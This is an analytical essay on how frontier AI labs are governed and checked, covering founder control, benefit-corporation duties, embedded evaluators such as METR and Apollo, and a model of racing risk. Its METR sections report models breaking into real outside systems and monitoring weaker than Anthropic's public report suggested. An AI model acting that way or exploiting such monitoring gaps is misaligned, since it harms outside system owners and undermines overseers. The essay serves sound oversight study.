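The main argument for the founders' special share is that it protects Anthropic from investors who care only about profit. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company wanted to insulate its leaders from outside shareholder pressure. If the founders decided to stop training for a year, shareholders who objected could sell their stock but couldn't vote the founders out. The founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, and the special share lets them do so without losing control.

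This is a good defence when the founders want to be careful and investors don't, but it doesn't help when the founders are wrong. Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, so it can also opt out of some ordinary requirements, such as having a majority of independent directors.

The founders also have a lot of money at stake. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $21 billion at the closing price on 20 November. If they keep their pledges, each will still have about $4 billion. They don't need more than that, but they may find it hard to stop the work that made them rich.

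If most of the founders can't agree on how to cast their special vote, it follows the split among public shareholders. A dispute among them over safety could therefore give investors the influence that the special share was supposed to deny them, although only on matters that come to a general shareholder vote.

### What a public benefit corporation has to do

Delaware law requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance shareholders' interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated public benefit. Anthropic's stated public benefit is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. The law doesn't specify how much weight to give each of the three, so directors could comply whether they approved a halt or refused one.

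Courts will seldom second-guess directors. A director meets the duty to balance if the decision is informed and disinterested, and if at least one person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. A director could easily defend continuing to train models by arguing that a less careful rival would otherwise take the lead.

The legal status mostly helps by giving some protection to directors who want to stop, but it won't make reluctant ones do so. If shareholders sued because a halt had cost them money, the directors could answer that the law required them to consider other people's interests too.

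Only shareholders who own enough stock can sue to enforce the balancing duty. In a private company, the plaintiffs must together hold at least 2 percent of the shares, which was worth about $19 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. In a listed company, $2 million worth is enough, or about 22,500 Anthropic shares at the closing price on 20 November. Going public therefore made it much easier for shareholders to bring a case, but didn't improve their chances of winning.

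Members of the public can't bring such a case just because the company has put them at risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can't bring one on its own either, because its one share is almost worthless. The company must report to its shareholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit, but Delaware doesn't require an outsider to check the report.

### OpenAI's board tried to remove its chief executive

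On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board, which belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the business, clearly had the legal right to dismiss him. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

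This dismissal is the best available test of whether a board can overrule the head of a frontier lab, and the board lost. But it did not test whether a board can order a halt for safety reasons. An independent review later concluded that a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety, had led to the dismissal. The board also explained itself very poorly. Employees might have supported the board if they had seen strong evidence of danger.

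In October 2025 OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, in which the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation holds a 26 percent stake. Stokel-Walker reports that a memorandum with California's attorney general confirmed that the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the business. The memorandum also lets the foundation's Safety and Security Committee halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds.

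On paper, these powers are stronger than those of Anthropic's trust, which chooses only four of seven directors and can't block a release. Delaware's attorney general also obtained a term requiring the business's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide safety and security questions. Anthropic's directors have to balance the two. Because state officials negotiated OpenAI's terms, someone outside the company has standing to complain if it ignores them.

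The weakness in these powers is that many of the OpenAI foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has two partial answers to this concern. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends meetings of the business's board but doesn't vote.

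The committee's explicit power to halt also concerns releases. Altman, or someone designated in his place, ordinarily decides whether a model is safe enough to release, but the committee can halt the release. To stop training against his wishes, the foundation might have to replace the business's directors or get them to replace him. It would then face the same problem the board faced in 2023.

### Google DeepMind answers to Alphabet

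Google bought DeepMind in 2014. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind had spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would give it more independence, and that Google had ended the talks. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with another of its AI teams.

Google DeepMind is now a unit of Alphabet with no separate power to stop. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, could recommend a halt and might well get one, since he is hard to replace. But Alphabet's management could overrule him, and no trust or foundation could intervene. Alphabet is an ordinary company, so its directors don't have the legal duty that Anthropic's do to balance shareholders' interests with the public benefit. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of the shareholder votes, so they could protect a cautious decision from other investors if they agreed with it.

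Alphabet's simple structure means its leaders could order a stop without first settling who was in charge, and the company would still have advertising income. But nobody inside the company has the job of stopping it if its leaders are wrong.

### Staff who object

OpenAI's employees defeated their board in 2023 without any formal power over it, so staff could presumably also resist a chief executive who was taking too many risks. In the autumn of 2026, two well-placed people tried to apply pressure by quitting. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September and warned that AI could cause human extinction. He spoke at a protest outside the company's San Francisco headquarters on the day its shares began trading. More than 100 people there demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, according to Nolan. Digital Market Reports (October 2026) reported that David Robinson, who had led the writing of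 OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary.

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged others to follow. People who leave deprive a lab of their skills and make it harder for the lab to present itself as the responsible choice. They can also speak more freely. Coxon's departure drew much attention to the risks, although outsiders can't tell whether it contributed to Anthropic's decision in November to delay training.

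An argument for staying is that employees keep their influence. They can notice a bad test result, refuse to sign off on a model or persuade a manager to wait. At Anthropic, they may also have a vote that matters. Suppose, to simplify, that 5,000 employees each had one vote on whether to help the founders overrule the trust, with 2,600 against and 2,400 in favour. If 300 of the opponents had already resigned in protest, the founders would win by 2,400 to 2,300.

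But staying helps only if those who stay are prepared to use their influence. Managers have little cause to worry about an employee who always finds a reason to stay. OpenAI's staff were powerful in 2023 because hundreds of them threatened to leave together. Employees who worry about safety could make a similar threat in advance, by agreeing on what their lab must not do and promising to resign together if it does. That would combine some of the advantages of leaving and staying, but it would be difficult to organise, and the organisers might lose their jobs.

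Shareholdings make such a threat less likely. An employee who owns $5 million of stock and expects a long halt to cut its price by 30 percent would expect to lose $1.5 million by supporting the halt. In 2023, OpenAI's employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion when Altman's dismissal put the deal in doubt. Some had millions of dollars at stake, though employees also had other reasons to want him back, including loyalty and the board's failure to explain itself.

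Stock can also make people more independent. Someone who has sold $5 million of shares can afford to resign, while a colleague with a mortgage and no savings may not be able to. The pressure is greatest on people who can't yet sell their shares or would lose them by leaving. A lab that wanted its staff to act as a check could let those who resign over safety keep the shares they were due to receive. It would do better to let someone who owns none of its stock decide which resignations qualify.

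## Can outsiders check what the lab says?

Directors or employees can stop a lab in time only if someone notices a problem, and the public mostly has to rely on what the lab chooses to disclose. Cigarette makers, Boeing and the owners of America's nuclear power plants all pointed to experts checking on them, with very different results.

### Cigarettes, aircraft and nuclear plants

In January 1954, American cigarette companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. Recent studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the companies promised to pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health" through a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee. Their public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton, helped plan the committee and supplied some of its staff.

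Many scientists who took the money did honest work. Michael Cummings and colleagues (1991) surveyed researchers funded by the committee's successor and found that the vast majority believed smoking causes serious and often fatal diseases. The companies did not need to corrupt them, because they could pay for research on other questions, such as heredity, and tell the public that scientists were still studying whether smoking causes disease. In 2006, a federal judge ruled that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about smoking.

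The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some employees of aircraft makers certify parts of new aircraft on its behalf. At Boeing, these employees checked the right thing, but they worked for the company they were checking. In a survey Boeing ran in 2016, while developing the 737 MAX, 39 percent of the employees who answered said they had felt undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it.

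A committee of the US House of Representatives published those figures in 2020, after two MAX crashes had killed 346 people. In both crashes, software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when this software activated by mistake, and found the result catastrophic. The committee concluded that several of the employees who represented the FAA knew about this test and did not tell the agency.

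After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It sends teams of experts, some borrowed from other companies' plants, to spend about two weeks at each plant. They watch the operators, interview the staff and grade the plant. The political scientist Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how INPO then shamed the heads of badly run plants in front of other chief executives. The industry's insurer required INPO membership and considered the grades when it set premiums.

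The companies put up with this because they believed that another serious accident at any plant could ruin all of them, which is what Rees's title refers to. Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s, but the government had also tightened its own rules, so the whole drop can't be credited to INPO.

INPO also needed the government's help. It had criticised the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. On 31 March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's management was to blame, and the chairman and president soon left. Managers could ignore INPO's advice for a while, but not once the regulator, which Rees calls the gorilla in the closet, stepped in.

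INPO worked better than the other two because its inspectors could see the hazard, did not answer to the managers they were judging, and had the backing of an insurer and a regulator. But it keeps its reports confidential, so people who live near a plant can't read them. Most of the companies also had local monopolies at the time, so they lost little by showing one another how they worked. AI labs compete for the same customers and staff, so they would be much less willing to let a rival's engineers inspect them for two weeks.

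### Five questions for any arrangement

The three cases suggest what to ask about anyone who claims to be checking a lab:

- Who chooses the checkers and pays them?
- What can they see?
- Whom can they interview?
- Who controls what they publish?
- What follows from a bad finding?

A good answer to one question can partly make up for a bad answer to another. INPO's secrecy did less harm because people with power over the plants knew what it had found. If nobody with power over the firm reads a secret report, the firm can ignore it.

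### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026, Amodei promised that Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its training process and its finished models. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reported Anthropic's announcement on 15 October that six people from METR now had almost the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk team. They also had company computers and desks, and Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis.

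METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports on weaker terms since 2025, and these reviews already caught mistakes. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report on AI automating research. It found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey about what its model could do had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone.

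Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic argues in the report that its models probably can't do much in secret, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that its monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm if it did occur.

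METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. It had much less confidence in the arguments about alignment and safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If METR is right, more capable Anthropic models could be dangerous even if the company's precautions stayed as good as they are now.

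On 5 November, METR published another study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from 12 August. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

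METR estimated from this study that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Anthropic's scores on a broad index of capabilities had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

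Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR says that much of the removed evidence was open to several interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine all the evidence. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty.

The terms of the two studies differed in an unexpected way:

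| | Review of the August report's section on misalignment | November study of research speed |
|---|---|---|
| What METR used | Only Anthropic's internal version of the report | Interviews and extensive internal data |
| What Anthropic could block | The whole review, or any part of it | Any non-public information, but not METR's main conclusions about risk |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

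Anthropic removed more when it had less power to do so, probably because METR had seen more secrets. Even so, the November terms are better. Suppose, hypothetically, that an evaluator reviews 100 risk reports and finds half of them convincing. If the labs veto 40 of the 50 critical reviews, readers will see 50 favourable reviews and ten critical ones, and will think that 83 percent of the reports were convincing instead of 50 percent. Anthropic deserves credit for letting METR publish its harsh review when it could have vetoed it, but outsiders shouldn't have to depend on a lab's goodwill.

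METR's access also shows how much a lab's wording can matter. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the company might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement may have been accurate, but anyone who relied on it would have thought the company was further from doubling its research speed than it was.

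Preparing for an inspection can also uncover incidents a lab has missed. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its models' behaviour and found three cases in which the models had broken into real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that, while gathering material for METR, staff came across records they had missed and found a fourth case among them. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

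### Whether METR is independent enough

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November study apart from free use of Anthropic's models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. In August, METR said it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. It could therefore keep operating if one company cut off its access, although Anthropic still chose METR for the study.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside. He also thinks that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has.

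METR called Anthropic's report far from adequate, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that friendship has made it lenient. But Gyges is right that METR lacks authority. Like INPO before the regulator closed Peach Bottom, METR can see problems and complain about them but can't make anyone fix them. Anthropic could strengthen METR's position by promising several years of access in advance and letting someone else choose the next evaluator.

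### OpenAI's pilot

On 12 September, after details of the Hugging Face attack alarmed many people in the field, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo Research studies whether models deceive the people who built them, Goodfire is a company that examines what happens inside a model as it works, and Transluce is a nonprofit that investigates how models behave.

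| Assessor | What it will examine | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
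| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December, with no published results on internal-only models |

These terms are better than OpenAI's old ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) said that the company reviewed and approved what outside testers published. The company's sample contract even made its own terms confidential. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it warned that the public shouldn't regard the evaluation as robust oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that relied on private information.

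The assessors can now describe the limits on their work. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it will publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce is taking no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve the staff it sends. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove private information from its report, but the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete version. That committee can halt a release, so a bad finding could have consequences even if the public never sees the evidence.

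*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms for publication. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the missing evidence affects what readers can conclude. Mowshowitz approves of the choice of assessors but thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

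The pilot still falls well short of Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them.

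Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule is sensible because an employee may be wrong or repeating gossip. But employees are most useful to an inspector when they know something the company would prefer not to confirm. Apollo can at least tell the public when OpenAI has refused.

OpenAI has also dismissed three researchers whom it accused of sharing information with METR. The researchers deny it. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and any company needs to be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets. But even a justified dismissal would make other employees nervous about talking to assessors. OpenAI could reduce that fear by telling all staff in writing that they may discuss safety with any embedded assessor, since the assessors already have to protect confidential information.

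California's SB 53 protects employees who work on catastrophic risk if they report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. That list doesn't include private evaluators such as METR.

Apollo Research's account of its pilot with OpenAI has become less favourable. When Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced the pilot in November, Apollo hoped to follow models through training, testing and use inside OpenAI. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the pilot as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo may therefore be unable to tell whether the models would act against their users or whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this.

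OpenAI told its earlier critics that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It also said that assessors can ask to talk to employees who are not on the approved list. Starting with limited access is a reasonable way to learn, particularly when unreleased models are attractive targets for theft. But Anthropic gave METR much broader access a month earlier despite the same lack of standards, so inexperience doesn't fully explain OpenAI's limits.

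A large team can't make up for narrow access. If Apollo's six people work full time for four months, they will spend about 24 person-months at OpenAI, roughly four times what METR spent on its November study of Anthropic. That is plenty of time to examine one part of one model's training thoroughly, but the team won't learn what happened in the rest.

### Google DeepMind lets outsiders test its models

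Google DeepMind appears to have no embedded evaluators. In February and March 2026, it joined Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in METR's study of AI agents inside the companies. METR says none of the companies removed information important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it. That is a good result, but the study covered only one month.

Google otherwise relies on outsiders mostly for testing. Before releasing Gemini 3 in November 2025, it gave the UK AI Security Institute early access and had Apollo Research and other private testers assess the model. Such tests can show what a nearly finished model will do, but not what went wrong while the company was building it. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing final versions could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

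An embedded evaluator might have noticed Google's accidental penalty for mentioning shortcuts. Google could start by giving an evaluator access to one training run from beginning to end and the right to say what it couldn't see.

### Who can make a lab open its doors

METR, Apollo and the other private evaluators need a lab's permission to examine its work, and the lab can withdraw that permission. Governments have more power, but less than one might expect.

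The UK AI Security Institute doesn't need the labs' money and has some of the best testers in the world, but no British law lets it demand models, so it depends on labs agreeing to provide them. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also tests models by agreement. The US government has other ways to apply pressure. In June it used export controls to suspend Anthropic's newest models, though taking a model off the market is a very crude way to find out whether it is safe.

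The White House Accord has given outsiders some access. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI presents its November pilot as meeting its commitments under the Accord, and he finds this plausible. He also points out that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything. If a pilot this narrow is enough to meet those commitments, the Accord requires much less than Altman promised.

Under SB 53, a large developer has to report serious safety incidents to California within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It also has to explain how it uses outside assessors, but it doesn't have to use any. The attorney general can investigate a suspected violation and demand documents. These powers could expose a lie after the fact, but they don't provide for inspections while a lab is training a model.

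The European Union has the strongest powers. Its Code of Practice asks companies to have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, with exceptions, including for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is law. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents, require access to a model and its source code, and appoint independent experts to examine the model. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue pace, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation.

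The threat of EU action could therefore push labs to cooperate with outside checks. By December, however, the EU had held these powers for only four months, and they apply most clearly to models sold in Europe. A lab might dispute whether they cover a model that only its own staff use, though some of the worst risks may arise from such internal use. The AI Office would also need enough skilled staff to understand the material it requests.

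### Scoring the arrangements

The table gives each arrangement a score from 0 to 2 on each question:

- **Choice and pay:** 2 if the firm neither chooses nor pays the checkers, 1 if it does one of these or shares control with other firms, and 0 if it does both.
- **Access:** 2 if they can see roughly what they need, 1 if they see selected private material, and 0 if they see almost nothing useful.
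- **Interviews:** 2 if they can question almost anyone, 1 if they can question some people, and 0 if they have no right to question anyone.
- **Publication:** 2 if they can publish their conclusions and evidence, 1 if they can publish only part of this, and 0 if they can publish neither.
- **Consequences:** 2 if someone outside the firm will learn of a bad finding and can force a change, 1 if this is doubtful, and 0 if the firm alone decides what to do.

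| Arrangement | Choice and pay | Access | Interviews | Publication | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco Industry Research Committee | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Boeing's employees acting for the FAA | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| INPO | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| METR at Anthropic since October 2026 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI's pilot | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| METR's month-long study, as it applied to Google | 1 | 1 | Unclear | 1 | 0 |
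| UK AI Security Institute | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Some of these scores are debatable. METR gets a 1 for interviews at Anthropic because 15 interviews are few for such a large company, but METR seems freer to talk to people there than Apollo is at OpenAI. OpenAI's score for choice and pay is based on Transluce's terms, and Goodfire's arrangement might deserve a lower one. The AI Office's scores are based on its legal powers because it has had little time to use them.

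Anthropic's arrangement is more useful today than OpenAI's, so adding up the rows would be misleading because it would put the two companies level. OpenAI gets a point for consequences because its foundation's safety committee will read at least one full report. But the committee can act only on what the assessors find, and they can't find much where OpenAI won't let them look. Anthropic's arrangement would be better still if METR's complete findings had to go to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can at least replace directors.

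No lab's private arrangement scores 2 for consequences, and INPO's history suggests that this is the most serious gap. An obvious remedy is to combine private arrangements with public powers. Embedded evaluators could do most of the checking, and a regulator could step in when a lab ignored their findings or asked them to leave.

### Secrets worth protecting

Anthropic says its November redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is plausible. If Anthropic has found a way to make AI research go twice as fast, publishing the method could help other developers build dangerous models sooner. But a company that cared only about profit would also want to keep the method from its competitors, and the stated reason doesn't help outsiders judge whether Anthropic removed only what it had to.

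Security is also a problem. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and had later probed its systems for weaknesses. It believes they got no sensitive information, but someone who wanted to steal a lab's secrets might find it easier to attack a small nonprofit than the lab itself. Having evaluators work on the lab's premises and computers, as METR and Transluce have agreed to do, removes much of that danger.

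*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants companies to have time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but the delay should have a fixed limit, such as 90 days. Otherwise, a company could hide an embarrassing finding by never finishing the repair.

Secrecy can also harm safety. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues that labs' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague to simply verify, so evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that labs learn about one another's safety methods mostly from what they publish, because sharing such details privately is hard. Outside scientists also need the evidence to judge whether an evaluator was careful, since they may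 not be able to tell from its verdict alone.

METR already uses one good compromise, a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A lab could also let evaluators publish ratios instead of raw figures, so that readers could learn that Anthropic's progress has doubled without learning how much computing power it used in a training run. Many secrets in this industry quickly become outdated, so labs could agree to release most of the withheld evidence after a year unless they could explain why it was still dangerous.

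In the meantime, labs could apply SB 53's rule on redactions to evaluators' reports. When a company removes something from a document that the law requires it to publish, it must describe what kind of information it removed, justify the removal as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. Labs could also let a second team, with no ties to METR, read the complete evidence and write its own conclusions before seeing METR's. If the two teams agreed, the public would have much more reason to trust a verdict whose evidence it could not see.

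## Does the lab's presence lower the total risk?

Even if a lab passes all five tests and keeps its promises, its presence may make the world more dangerous. Suppose its models are half as dangerous as its rivals', the rivals copy its safeguards, it could survive on other income, an outside panel decides when it must stop, and inspectors publish whatever they find. Suppose it is also very good at building AI. Its success draws investors to the whole industry, and three competitors cut their safety testing from six months to two to keep up.

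The five conditions are mostly about how a firm behaves, whereas the stewardship claim is about the risk from everyone's AI.

### A model with invented numbers

Let r_0 be the risk of catastrophe if the lab had never existed. Now that it exists, it has a chance q of leading when AI becomes truly dangerous, and the risk in that case is r_L. Otherwise a rival leads. The rival is more dangerous than it would have been by an amount a, because the lab made everyone hurry, and less dangerous by an amount t, because the rival adopted some of the lab's standards. Then

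change in risk = q·r_L + (1 − q)(r_0 + a − t) − r_0.

Suppose the lab has a 30 percent chance of leading, the risk is 7 percent if it leads, and the risk would have been 10 percent without it. Acceleration adds 1.5 percentage points and standards transfer removes 0.5. The total risk is then

0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × (10 + 1.5 − 0.5) = 2.1 + 7.7 = 9.8 percent,

so the lab makes the world slightly safer. If acceleration adds 2.5 points instead, the total is 10.5 percent and the lab makes the world more dangerous, although it is exactly as careful as before. The break-even point is

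a = t + q(r_0 − r_L)/(1 − q) = 0.5 + (0.3 × 3)/0.7 ≈ 1.8 points.

The table shows how much acceleration the lab could cause before it did more harm than good, changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Break-even acceleration |
|---|---|
| The figures above | 1.8 points |
| The lab has a 10 percent chance of leading | 0.8 points |
| The lab has a 50 percent chance of leading | 3.5 points |
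| The risk is 9 percent if the lab leads | 0.9 points |
| Rivals adopt none of its standards | 1.3 points |

A lab with almost no chance of leading lowers the total risk only if making its rivals safer reduces risk more than speeding them up adds to it, while a lab with a good chance of leading can justify far more acceleration. This may help explain why a firm that sets out to lead by example can end up trying to be first, because a better chance of winning seems to justify the speed needed to win.

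It is also easy to underestimate r_L. The 7 percent has to be the lab's risk at the end of a race, with rivals close behind. If it is instead the risk when the lab can take its time, and the race adds 1.5 points to the lab's own risk as well as its rivals', the total becomes 10.25 percent and the break-even point falls from 1.8 points to 1.25.

### Which of these numbers anyone can measure

Nobody can measure the risk of an event that has never happened, so r_0 and r_L are guesses. Tests of finished models give some idea of the gap between labs, but a lab whose models are better at refusing to help with biological weapons today may not be better at controlling a superintelligence. Outsiders can estimate q roughly by comparing the labs' models, money and computing power. They can sometimes tell when a standard spread, but not how many points of risk it removed.

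The effect of acceleration is even harder to estimate because it depends on two unknowns: how many months sooner dangerous AI arrives, and how much risk each lost month adds. The lab in the example could bring dangerous AI forward by about 18 months before doing net harm if each lost month adds 0.1 points of risk, but by less than four months if each adds 0.5 points.

Forecasters can at least try to estimate the first part. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay slows overall progress by only two or three days, which suggests that starting one training run six weeks early would not speed it up much either. But his estimate covers one delay late in the race, so it doesn't measure the effect of the five years Anthropic spent hiring researchers, raising money and competing for customers.

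No one can therefore show whether Anthropic has lowered or raised the total risk. In the example, the lab's benefit is 0.2 points, far smaller than the uncertainty in any of the inputs. The evidence on acceleration still matters because it can make one answer more likely.

### Evidence that Anthropic sped up the race

Zarkesh, who joined Anthropic in October 2024, believes the company has "significantly accelerated the AI race" by advancing the frontier, helping Chinese labs through distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers), and pressuring OpenAI and Google to focus on recursive self-improvement.

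His account is useful because he saw the company from inside and praises much of what it does. He says he had been proud of his work and was deeply unsettled to think it might have made the world worse. But he gives no figures, and his three points are not equally strong.

Distillation has happened. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. But without Claude, those labs could have copied more from OpenAI's models, so Anthropic is responsible only for what they gained from also having Claude.

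Anthropic plausibly puts pressure on its rivals, but the effect is hard to trace. OpenAI's published training losses show its models improving much faster since February 2026, and METR found a similar acceleration at Anthropic. Neither finding shows who caused the acceleration. OpenAI might have pursued self-improving AI just as hard without Anthropic, because it wanted to build AI that outperforms people long before Anthropic existed.

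After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red", and the next spring the company merged its two main AI teams. We know that ChatGPT changed Google's plans because Google's reaction became public. Evaluators embedded at OpenAI or Google could find better evidence of Anthropic's effect on those companies by checking planning documents for whether the company moved a release forward, shortened a test or reassigned staff because of something Anthropic had done.

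Zarkesh also describes a change in Anthropic's attitude to speed. At first it was unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. Then it meant to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later it came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. The public record fits this account. *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* (rahulxyz, 2026) quotes Amodei telling a podcast years ago that "we shouldn't be racing ahead" or building models far bigger than other organisations'. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3, which it said beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on common tests.

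rahulxyz concludes that people should ignore anything the labs say about AI's risks. That goes too far, because some of the best evidence against Anthropic comes from its own reports. But the change of attitude does matter for the model. A lab that tries not to accelerate the field has some limit on a, and Anthropic gave up that limit.

### What its founders did at OpenAI

Critics have long made a related charge about the years before Anthropic. In January 2020, OpenAI researchers published a paper on scaling laws, showing that language models improve predictably with more data, computing power and size. Four of its authors, including Amodei, were among Anthropic's seven founders. The paper gave every other lab a reason to build bigger models.

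Amodei also helped lead the work on GPT-3. The journalist Karen Hao reports in *Empire of AI* (2025) that he wanted to train it on all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, while some colleagues preferred to increase the scale gradually. He recognised that larger models could be more dangerous, but argued that OpenAI should build them as fast as possible and delay their release.

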